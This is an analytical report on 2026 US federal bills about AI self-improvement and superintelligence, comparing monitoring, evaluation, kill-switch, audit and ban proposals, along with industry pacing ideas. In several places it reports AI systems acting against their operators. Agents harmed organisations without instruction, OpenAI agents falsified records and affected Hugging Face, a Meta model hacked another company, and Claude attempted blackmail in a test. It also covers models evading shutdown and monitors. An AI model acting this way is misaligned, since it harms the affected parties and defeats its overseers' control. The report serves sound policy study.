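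*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) assesses the argument that talk of extinction distracts from immediate concerns about AI. One premise of this argument is that such talk leads politicians to concentrate their bills on future AI. The paper finds the argument largely unsupported, because attention to immediate concerns had not fallen and had sometimes grown. Its analysis predates the alarm of 2026, when many more lawmakers began to discuss extinction.

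Congress's actions in 2026 still give little support to the critics' fear. Solender reported that in the week that dozens of members called for urgent action, the Speaker was preparing a floor vote on a data-centre bill. At the end of September, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a fairly weak one on electricity costs. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect consumers from the cost of powering data centres.

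If any subject lost lawmakers' time, it was extinction, which gave way to household bills. Talk of extinction may still have drawn attention from other subjects, because staff who spent September on superintelligence might otherwise have worked on privacy or hiring discrimination. Checking this would require comparing how much committee and staff time those subjects received before and after the summer.

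### How 2026 differs from the earlier waves

New products or visible technical progress prompted most earlier attention to AI. In 2026 lawmakers were also responding to harm that AI agents had done to real organisations without being told to, which is harder to dismiss as speculation. Nobody had died, though, and the agents' behaviour was far from a takeover.

Lawmakers' sources also changed. In 2016, company witnesses reassured Congress. In 2023, chief executives warned it while continuing to compete. By September 2026, some chief executives were saying their industry should slow down, a researcher had given up shares to warn the public, and outside investigators had examined one company's internal records. Lawmakers had more independent evidence, but most information about self-improvement still came from companies with a stake in the outcome.

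The danger that concerned lawmakers became more specific. Officials had described self-improving AI in 2016 but set it aside, and it hardly came up in 2023. The operative part of the Sanders–Casar bill deals with self-improvement. It would restrict systems that could help create AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

The law has changed much less. By early December 2026, Congress had not enacted any of the bills on superintelligence or AI self-improvement. The latest wave of warnings was the most detailed, but it had so far led to weaker federal requirements than the previous wave. Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked, required developers to report on their largest training runs, while the federal testing that followed Trump's June 2026 order was voluntary.

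Committees had nonetheless begun to compete for the subject. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, had not ruled out a select panel on AI, but that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdictions. Baumgartner and Jones would expect this competition when a small group loses control of an issue. The committee leaders may care more about data centres and technology companies than about extinction, but their competition is still a change from 2018, when Comstock could dismiss general AI in a sentence and turn to workforce training, and no other committee was trying to take the subject from her.

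## What the federal bills would do about AI self-improvement

By early December 2026, members of Congress had introduced or announced at least seven bills about AI systems that might escape human control. The mildest would change what federal testers ask AI companies, while the strictest would ban superintelligence and send some violators to prison. Congress has passed none of them, and those still pending will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

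To compare the bills, consider a hypothetical developer called Larch. AI writes most of Larch's code and leads a quarter of its research, which is close to what Anthropic reported about itself in 2026. Larch sells one model to the public and has trained a stronger one with 3 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Only Larch's staff use the stronger model, and they are using it to help design the next one.

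| Bill | Sponsors and date | What triggers it | Main duty | Enforcing body and penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act (H.R. 10180) | Whitesides (D) and Harrigan (R), August 2026 | A company agrees to federal testing before release | Disclose, on request, how far AI helped to build the model | NIST; no penalty | Introduced |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Hawley (R) and Blumenthal (D), September 2025 | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations | Take part in testing and hand over materials | Department of Energy; at least $1 million a day | In the Senate Commerce Committee |
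| Frontier Act | Obernolte (R) and Trahan (D), July 2026 | The company's revenue and resources | Undergo audits and assessments | Commerce Department; civil or criminal penalties | Introduced |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer (D) and Lawler (R), September 2026 | None | None; NIST would publish voluntary guidelines | NIST; no penalty | Announced |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D) and Moran (R), July 2026 | Developing advanced AI systems | Keep a way to suspend or shut them down | WLRN mentions neither | Introduced |
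| Human Control Over AI Act | Khanna (D), September 2026 | Recursive self-improvement, or a model changing its own controls | Stop until an agency approves | A new agency; criminal penalties | Planned at the end of September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I) and Casar (D), September 2026 | Superintelligence, signs of it, or advanced AI development | Never build the first; pause the rest until rules exist | A new Department of AI; up to 20 years in prison | Introduced |

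### Measuring how much research AI does

The bill by George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan is the only one devoted entirely to automated AI research. The U.S. House of Representatives' four-page *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) would make two changes to the law that governs NIST. The agency's director would have to assess trends in what AI systems can do, including how well they do AI research autonomously. In any agreement to test a frontier model before its release, the director would also have to require that the company disclose, if asked, how much AI helped build the model and that the test cover the model's own ability to do AI research.

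NIST could ask, for example, for any measure of AI use that the company already keeps, an estimate of how much of the work AI did without human review, and the method behind that estimate. The estimate would probably be the most valuable, because public figures such as Anthropic's 80% of merged code do not separate code that an engineer read closely from code that nobody read, a difference that matters a great deal for oversight.

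The bill restricts the director and sets no penalty for companies, and Harrigan's office has stressed that participation would stay voluntary. If a company refuses the conditions, NIST cannot sign the agreement and loses the chance to test the model. At worst, the government would learn less than it does now. Companies that already publish such figures would have little reason to refuse, but a company with something embarrassing to report would have more.

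The agreements also cover only "pre-deployment" testing. Larch would have to describe how AI had helped build the model it was about to sell, and NIST might learn from this that a stronger model had done some of the work. But if Larch never meant to release the stronger model, the agreements would not cover testing it. PRIA's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act*, a page that tracks the bill, lists Harrigan as the bill's only cosponsor.

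#### The Hawley–Blumenthal evaluation bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make testing compulsory for any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's revoked order. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing programme. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. Those who refused would be fined at least $1 million a day, which is 1% of daily revenue for a company that takes in $36.5 billion a year. The bill sets no maximum fine.

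A developer would have to comply before releasing its model, but complying would only mean taking part in the tests and supplying the information. The model would not have to pass. Even if the department reported that a model deceives its operators and evades shutdown, the developer could legally release it the next day.

The bill's ban on release applies only to released systems, since the bill defines "deploy" as providing access outside the developer's custody. The 2025 comparison of laws that found gaps in the treatment of internal use treats the whole bill as enforceable only against such systems, but the fine also applies to the duty to take part, and the bill counts anyone who takes steps to begin a covered training run as a developer. If the bill is read this way, officials could demand the weights of Larch's unreleased model. Larch might answer that the bill covers only systems "for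 use in interstate or foreign commerce" and that its staff are not customers, and a court would have to decide.

Testers would collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control. The bill gives seven alternative definitions of a loss-of-control scenario. The first is a system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which would include a chatbot that replies in French when asked for English. Such a broad definition does little harm in a bill that is mostly about gathering data, but it would matter if Congress later copied it into a law that restricts what companies can do.

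Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend permanent rules to Congress based on its tests. The bill lists AI self-improvement, which it calls "automated AI development capabilities", among the subjects for this analysis. The department would also have to propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, and the bill names nationalisation as one possibility. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

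Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post on the bill, objected that compulsory disclosure backed by fines is effectively regulation and would certainly lead to more. It also pointed out that the bill provides no new money. The first objection is partly right, but officials who cannot reject a model have much less power than most regulators. The lack of money may be the bigger obstacle, because the department would have to pay for skilled testers and computing power from its existing budget.

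The trigger is also poorly suited to AI self-improvement. Thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a comment by a METR employee, posting as Tenobrus, who argues that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. If so, as AI systems get better at research, developers can train more capable models below a fixed threshold. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. Another tracker, LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, lists no action on the bill since the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025.

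### Auditing companies and suspending their work

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the Frontier Act on 23 July 2026 with four cosponsors. According to WLRN, the bill would require audits and assessments of AI developers, depending on a company's revenue and resources. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security could license independent organisations to examine companies' practices and how they respond to the risks they find. If a company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict its AI development. Companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties.

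This gives officials a power that the evaluation bill does not, and the trigger does not go out of date as training becomes more efficient. But the trigger could miss a small company with a dangerous model, which was Gavin Newsom's complaint about SB 1047.

The word "imminent" is important for AI self-improvement. It fits a case in which agents are attacking a power grid, but it fits Larch's case poorly. Larch's internal model is helping to design a successor that may be only somewhat more capable, and that successor may help to design another. If this process ends in a loss of control, a regulator could examine each step before the last and find no imminent catastrophe. By the time the danger was imminent, the company might no longer be able to obey an order to stop.

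Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the AI law group LawAI, has criticised a similar limit in another draft bill. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he said the only bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October. That draft would have let the government block dangerous models only when they posed imminent catastrophic harm. One argument for the limit is that officials who could halt a company's research over a remote danger could easily misuse that power. A drafter could meet both concerns by letting officials act on activities named in the bill, such as a model training its successor without review, and by giving the company a quick appeal.

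John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have been revising a bill that Thune and Klobuchar introduced in November 2023. Drafts of the revised bill would make AI companies legally responsible for mitigating the harms their models cause, according to a Politico report cited by WLRN. As of mid-September, the senators had not formally introduced the new version.

### Shutting systems down

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies that develop advanced AI systems to maintain ways to suspend or shut them down, which could include cutting off users' access. The requirement resembles one in SB 1047. A developer can easily meet it for a model that runs only on the developer's own computers. Larch could write a procedure, test it every month and show an inspector the results.

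The duty is much harder to meet once copies of the model are running elsewhere. A switch also doesn't help until someone knows they need to use it, and OpenAI took roughly a week to find out what its agents had done to Hugging Face. In September, Lieu asked Dario Amodei to certify that Anthropic could turn off its models "now and in the future". The future is harder to certify because nobody can test a switch on a model that does not exist yet, and that model may be better at getting around it.

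AI self-improvement complicates a shutdown. If Larch shut down its internal model today, the code, training data and design choices it had already contributed to its successor would remain. Larch would need records detailed enough to find them, or it would have to discard the successor too. Shutting down would also stop most of the company's programming, which gives managers a reason to wait and hope that an alarm is false.

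Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced the Stop Rogue AI Act in early September. The bill deals with agents that organisations already use. It would have NIST write guidelines on how to keep track of agents, verify who built them, monitor their actions and decide whether those actions are acceptable. Common Dreams notes that the guidelines would be voluntary. Larch could use them to monitor its research agents, but they would not limit what the agents research.

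### Prohibiting self-improvement until rules exist

Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would enact the ban on self-improving AI that he called for in September, but with conditions for lifting it. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) summarises a CNBC report on the bill, which would prohibit models that recursively self-improve or that independently change their core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. Both prohibitions would last until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity.

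The new agency would license the training and deployment of models and write rules for test environments, kill switches and the advanced chips that laboratories use. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report directly to the agency. It would be a crime for employees to disable safeguards, logging or containment, or to knowingly deploy an unauthorised system. Companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model.

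Whether Larch is breaking this law depends on which definition of "recursively self-improve" applies. Anthropic's definition requires full autonomy, so Larch is not breaking the law under it, because people lead three-quarters of its research. Under Toby Ord's much broader definition, Larch has been breaking the law since its models began writing code for new models. The second prohibition is clearer, because Larch's logs would show whether a model had rewritten its own shutdown procedure.

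Resident auditors are a good way to address the fact that nobody outside a company can see how it uses its AI internally. The criminal provisions need more care, because safety researchers sometimes switch off a model's safeguards to learn what it would do without them. A law with no exception for authorised tests would punish researchers for work it should encourage.

Another difficulty is that the agency would focus on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, but not Meta, which disclosed in August that one of its models had hacked another company. To address foreign competition, Khanna would ask the administration to seek enforceable agreements and use targeted export controls against countries that build dangerous AI.

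Khanna said he based the bill on conversations with AI safety non-profits, including METR, MIRI and Palisade Research, not on what executives wanted. By the end of September 2026, he had shared a summary with CNBC but had not introduced the bill.

### Banning superintelligence

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of other advanced AI. The pause would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one.

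The third part bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the capacity to help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that some violations could lead to 20 years in prison. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* compares the penalties to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

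Under this bill, Larch could not train its next model until the department had opened and written its rules. It might also have to withdraw the internal model it already has. Engineers commonly let an AI agent edit the software around it, such as the instructions and tools it starts with. A prosecutor could say that such an agent is modifying its own functions.

The ban on deception could reach even further. Anthropic's Claude tried to blackmail a fictional executive in a laboratory test, and some of the OpenAI agents falsified records in July. If the ban applies to any model capable of deception, it would cover models that millions of people use. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs, so the sponsors evidently want something narrower. The ban's scope would depend on how the text qualifies those characteristics and how the department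 applies it.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

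Casar himself acknowledged the objection that a pause in one country would let others catch up. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence, but the American pause would not depend on them. Sanders compared the task to nuclear arms control and pointed out that Ronald Reagan had negotiated with the Soviet Union. But Reagan did not disarm before he negotiated, so the comparison supports an agreement better than it supports pausing first. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and creating a department and writing its first rules could easily take longer, which strengthens the objection.

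Supporters can reply that a lead is worth little if the winner cannot control what it has built.

Sanders also introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on 25 March. It would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. This would be much easier to enforce than a rule about research, because inspectors can see a building site. But Larch could keep improving its models in the data centres it already uses.

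### What the definitions would catch

Two bills define superintelligence in such similar wording that one was probably a source for the other. Both refer to AI that exhibits certain capabilities or "can easily be modified to exhibit" them. Both set the level at AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", but the definitions differ after that.

Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a system is superintelligent only if it meets three conditions. It must reach this level across "most domains or tasks", work autonomously for long stretches in open-ended environments, and have the potential to "independently modify or enhance its own functions" in ways that could plausibly get around human control.

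*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, requires the same level only across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Meeting this test is enough on its own, as is having the capability to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government.

Replacing "most" with "a broad range" makes the definition much easier to meet. A lawyer could already argue that the best models of 2026 match people across a broad range of written tasks, but "most" would be much harder to show. Because the summary says "match", it also covers AI that only equals human intelligence, which is closer to the usual meaning of AGI, although news reports described the bill as banning AI that exceeds human intelligence. Sanders and Casar attached prison sentences to a bill with the looser definition, while the evaluation bill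 uses the stricter one only to set what officials must study.

The bills describe AI self-improvement in two different ways. The evaluation bill's definition and the Sanders–Casar list of precursors concern a system that changes itself. The Whitesides–Harrigan bill concerns a system that can "autonomously facilitate or conduct research on or development of an artificial intelligence system", which need not be the system doing the research. Larch's internal model fits the second description if it works without supervision, but it may not fit the first, because it is designing a different model and does not change its own weights. The worry about AI self-improvement has always been mainly about AI systems building their successors, so a ban on self-modification could fail to cover the main concern and still cover an agent that edits its own list of tools.

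A ban on developing something also has to apply before the thing exists. Nobody can test an untrained model, and developers are poor at predicting what a new model will be able to do. The Sanders–Casar bill handles this by requiring plans in advance and by acting on precursors that appear in earlier models. Khanna would instead regulate an activity. An auditor can watch one model train another without first deciding how intelligent either is. The Whitesides–Harrigan wording can also be applied today, because NIST can give an existing model research tasks and see how it does. The test of whether a system could disempower humanity is the hardest to apply in time, since the only conclusive evidence would arrive too late.

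### Amodei's waiting period

Two proposals from industry try to limit the speed of AI self-improvement. Amodei wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, and he proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build its successor. These were in addition to the risk assessments, outside tests and resident evaluators he requested from Congress on 30 November.

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait. It also quotes Amodei, who called full recursive self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". He compared the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would keep the self-improvement loop from getting out of control and give people time to study each model. Anthropic's own 14-day rule exempts safety research, so the company can use a new model for that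 work immediately.

Suppose a developer needs 120 days to get from one model generation to the next, and so completes about 3.0 generations a year. If all work on the next generation stopped during the wait, a 60-day wait would lengthen each generation to 180 days and reduce the yearly total to about 2.0, a 33% drop. A 90-day wait would lengthen each generation to 210 days and reduce the total to about 1.7, a 43% drop.

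In practice the slowdown would be smaller, because people and the older models would keep working during the wait. If the wait lasts w days and research during it runs at a fraction f of its normal speed, a generation takes 120 + w(1 − f) days. If the quarter of Larch's research that AI leads stopped during the wait and the rest continued with the older model, f would be 0.75. A generation would then take 135 days with a 60-day wait or about 143 days with a 90-day wait, and Larch would still complete 2.7 or 2.6 generations a year. The slowdown would be smaller still if the older model could also lead some of the research.

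The wait would have much more effect if automation sped up the rest of the cycle. If the 120 days shrank to 30, the developer would complete about 12 generations a year without a wait and at most 4 with one, assuming nothing useful happened during the wait. However fast the other work became, a 60-day wait would allow no more than about 6 generations a year and a 90-day wait about 4, as long as each generation needed help from the one before. A compulsory wait would therefore rule out the ever-shorter cycles that Ord's singularity requires, which is perhaps the best argument for the wait.

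Enforcement would depend on which models count as new. Anthropic's rule applies to models that advance the frontier, so a developer could try to avoid it by claiming that an intermediate model does not advance the frontier, or by releasing improvements in steps too small to count. A law would need a test for which models count, and inspectors with access to the company's systems.

The wait is too short for critics who fear AI more than Amodei does. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, said that nothing in the proposals "would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating from where it is today". His claim has some support, since a developer that loses 10 or 15% of its model generations can make up for it by making each one better. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to approving models one at a time, because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous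 a model might become. They worry that companies would carry on as before, but with official approval.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the risk assessments but doubts that anyone could write a requirement that a determined company could not game. He notes that Anthropic already writes one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and another that it treats as its real policy.

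Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, objected from the other direction. He said that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it, and that established companies with many lawyers would write the rules. The waiting period is less open to this objection than the rest of the plan, because a fixed number of days leaves officials little discretion, although the power to extend it gives them more.

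Amodei argued that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. He supports three bills on chips and export controls. He still opposes a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

### Pachocki's capability limits

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers stop at agreed levels of capability instead of waiting for a fixed time. He meant this as an industry standard, but a legislature could put the same idea into law. In an essay OpenAI published in September, he wrote that he expected the current speed of progress to continue into recursive self-improvement.

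His measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text it has not seen; lower is better. Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the model assigns a probability p to the token that comes next. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over all tokens, and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that always narrows the choice to ten equally likely tokens has a perplexity of 10, and one that predicts everything perfectly has a perplexity of 1, as HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026) explains.

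*OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports the results on OpenAI's test data, which come from the company's own code.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity (calculated) | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
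| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further major abilities expected |

The company does not know what the next abilities will be. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki thinks AI might produce a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He doubts that work on monitoring would keep up, even with AI's help.

He therefore proposes that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and on what they must achieve before crossing it, with later limits to follow. His example of such an achievement is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, the tools that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He has not proposed a number for the limit. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) makes clear that the range of 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast of where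 new abilities may appear.

Perplexity has a large advantage over the definitions in the bills because a developer can measure it during pretraining, so a limit could stop a model before it is finished. Unlike the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, perplexity reflects better methods as well as more computing power. If Larch's AI found a way to train a much better model with the same chips, the new model's perplexity would be lower.

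The main weakness is that perplexity covers only pretraining. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's graph, although they came out almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 is far more capable. Most of the progress came from later stages of training, including training models to reason at length. A limit based on perplexity alone would not have restricted that progress. Pachocki lists this problem, which is why he wants other measurements too.

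Companies' scores are also hard to compare because the companies train on different data and divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft AI has shown that a common test is at least possible. Its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, backed the proposal and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for a Microsoft model on the same test data. But a regulator could not rely on a test set that one of the companies owns. It would need its own, kept secret so that nobody could train on it.

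## What holds back federal law, and what the states have enacted

By the autumn of 2026, members of Congress had written many bills about AI escaping human control. The Speaker, who decides when the House votes, had no plans to schedule votes on them, and the president called the danger a hoax. Some states had moved faster. California has required the largest developers to assess the dangers of models they use internally since January 2026, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027.

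### The Speaker and the calendar

Mike Johnson went on two Sunday programmes to explain his position on 13 September, the day after Dario Amodei published his first essay. *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) reports him saying that AI companies could halt their work at any time and had "no consensus among them" on what the guardrails should be. He also said Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the people building the technology. His main objection to a moratorium, quoted in TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, was that "China will overlap us".

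Johnson told NBC that some guardrails were necessary and that he would recall the House for a vote "if we had a solution". Fox News' *Johnson says US will win AI race* reported that in March he had asked for a single national framework that would protect children and avoid a patchwork of state rules, provided that government "resists the siren song of control".

His point that companies can stop on their own is weaker than it sounds, because a company that stops alone falls behind its rivals. He was right that the companies disagreed. By the end of November, Amodei wanted a waiting period before new models could help build their successors, while OpenAI's chief scientist wanted limits on capability. But legislatures regulate many industries whose companies disagree about what the rules should be.

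Members of Congress were about to leave Washington to campaign, which favored those who preferred to wait. Hindustan Times listed the short time in session among the obstacles, along with disagreement about how far any limits should go. The disagreement did not simply follow party lines. When Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released their bipartisan draft in June, a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A leading House Democrat also undercut the draft. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a party split between compromise with Republicans and sweeping regulation.

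Democrats had also failed to pass AI safety laws when they controlled the Senate. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) partly blame Chuck Schumer's private forums of 2023, which left the press and the public with little understanding of the bills or why they were needed. Schumer blames Republicans for abandoning the negotiations. Secrecy is at best a partial explanation, since Richard Blumenthal's public hearings in the same period did not produce a law either.

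### What the White House has asked for

Trump attacked the warnings in six social media posts on 14 September. He called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world "even wilder" than the Russia investigation or what he calls the global warming scam, according to Gulf News' *‘I am the hoax buster’*. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that he claimed to be a sufficient guardrail himself.

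Trump has not been consistent. Before September he had said he favoured kill switches, and on 13 September he told CBS News "we can put guardrails", though he thought the critics were raising "things that won't happen". Johnson gave reporters a narrower reading of "hoax", which Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* quotes: "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years." But few of those giving warnings had claimed that everyone would be. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had put the chance at more than 10%, which is a reason to take precautions but not a prediction that everyone will die.

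The administration has acted three times since June, and none of its actions limits AI self-improvement.

The executive order of 2 June led to voluntary federal testing of advanced models, focused on cybersecurity. Three days after the order, Senator Jim Banks asked agencies to include self-improving AI in any such tests, which suggests he did not think the order had settled the matter.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who attended, said the gathering would go down as "one of the most historic", in *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026). According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and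 a board committee. None of these is specific to AI self-improvement, though an auditor could examine how a company's models help build their successors. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, Gizmodo reported. The appointment gives companies and Congress a point of contact but does not oblige developers to do anything. Only Congress could give the Force power to make companies disclose or stop their research.

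### Which committee would write the law

No single committee in Congress has jurisdiction over AI self-improvement. The Senate sent the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill to its Commerce Committee, while the House sent Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's kill-switch bill to Homeland Security. Bills that assign work to NIST fall under the House Science Committee. Each committee can hold hearings on its part of the problem, and each chairman has a reason to keep jurisdiction over that part.

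Several senators have proposed a select committee, a panel a chamber sets up for a particular subject. Ruben Gallego suggested one the week Jacob Coxon resigned. Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, proposed one at the end of September because he thought Congress needed a dedicated panel to coordinate AI policy, according to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026).

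The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, made the argument that bears most directly on AI self-improvement. Its paper *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* calls for a panel of both chambers because it considers automated AI research a large and urgent enough threat to justify decisive action. But urgency is also a reason to use an existing committee, which could start in January, while a new panel has to find members, staff and a budget before it can write anything.

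The proposal became part of the contest to lead Senate Democrats. Senator Hickenlooper of Colorado, who had not yet endorsed a candidate, wrote to both contenders on 19 November (Hickenlooper 2026). He asked for a "day-one plan" on AI and suggested that they form a select committee and "consider banning Recursive Self-Improvement", a phrase AI researchers had used mostly among themselves. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who was challenging Schumer, had used almost the same words in a video the night before, according to CBS News' *Sen. Van Hollen calls for legislative action*.

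Van Hollen replied with a plan for a bipartisan joint committee. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) describes the plan and his call for mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies. He promised basic safety legislation within 100 days. He also wanted to clarify companies' liability for risks from internal development, including models they never intend to release, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026). Such liability would cover AI self-improvement, which most rules on released products do not cover.

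Ted Cruz, the outgoing chairman of the Commerce Committee, said a plan to take AI away from existing committees "makes no sense". Ron Wyden of Oregon, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see details, and Bernie Sanders did not immediately endorse the idea either (WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*). Van Hollen tried to address the objection by leaving legislation to the existing committees. That would make a joint panel easier to create, but its members could investigate automated research without being able to send a bill to the floor.

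Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer on 1 December. Lau and colleagues note that he had not said whether he supports a joint committee. He was already the favourite, and the ballot was secret, so the result is weak evidence of what senators think of the plan.

### The arguments for waiting

Opponents of new limits argue that an American law binds only companies within its reach. If automated research speeds up progress, losing a few months at the wrong time could matter much more than in an ordinary industry. Someone who believes in AI self-improvement therefore has more reason than a sceptic to take the objection about China seriously. In the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026), Daniel Castro urged pragmatic members of both parties to unite around American leadership and faster adoption. He contrasted this with an alliance of progressives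 and populists who want to slow development.

But a lead over China can also make caution easier. The Institute for Progress's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends extending the American lead, partly to gain time for managing the risks and leverage in negotiations. Chip export controls fit that plan and have support in both parties. Neither side of the debate has much evidence about how Beijing would respond to an American limit. China's minister of state security warned in September that AI endangered his country, but according to Gulf News he was worried about foreign powers using it to threaten social order, which is a different concern from losing control of it.

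Johnson's remark that Congress is less qualified than the companies is fair as a description. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Max Moran (2026) points out that Congress had its own technology advisers until 1995, when it lost them under Speaker Newt Gingrich, and he wants to rebuild that capacity. A shortage of experts is a good reason not to write detailed technical rules into a statute, but it doesn't prevent Congress from funding advisers or instructing an agency that has experts. The people Johnson considers better qualified also own shares in the companies they would be regulating.

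Fist and colleagues, who favour some action, make the most careful version of the argument that the risk is unproven. They are not certain that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks, because it is unclear how severe the dangers of automated research would be. They therefore propose only measures that would be cheap or useful even if the danger never appears, that do not penalise the more cautious companies, and that officials could not easily misuse.

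By that standard, uncertainty is a strong argument against a permanent ban but a weak one against George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan's bill, which would mainly have the government find out how much AI research is being done by AI. Someone who says the risk is unproven has reason to want better measurements. Johnson and Trump have not objected to that bill in particular, but the House has not voted on it.

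### What this Congress can still pass

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Restrictions on selling AI chips to China are the AI measure most likely to become law before then, because members can attach them to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries both support this. Pressure for the restrictions grew in November after revelations about chip exports and a scandal involving the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. One proposal would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. Such a law could slow automated research in China, but it would not affect how American companies use their models.

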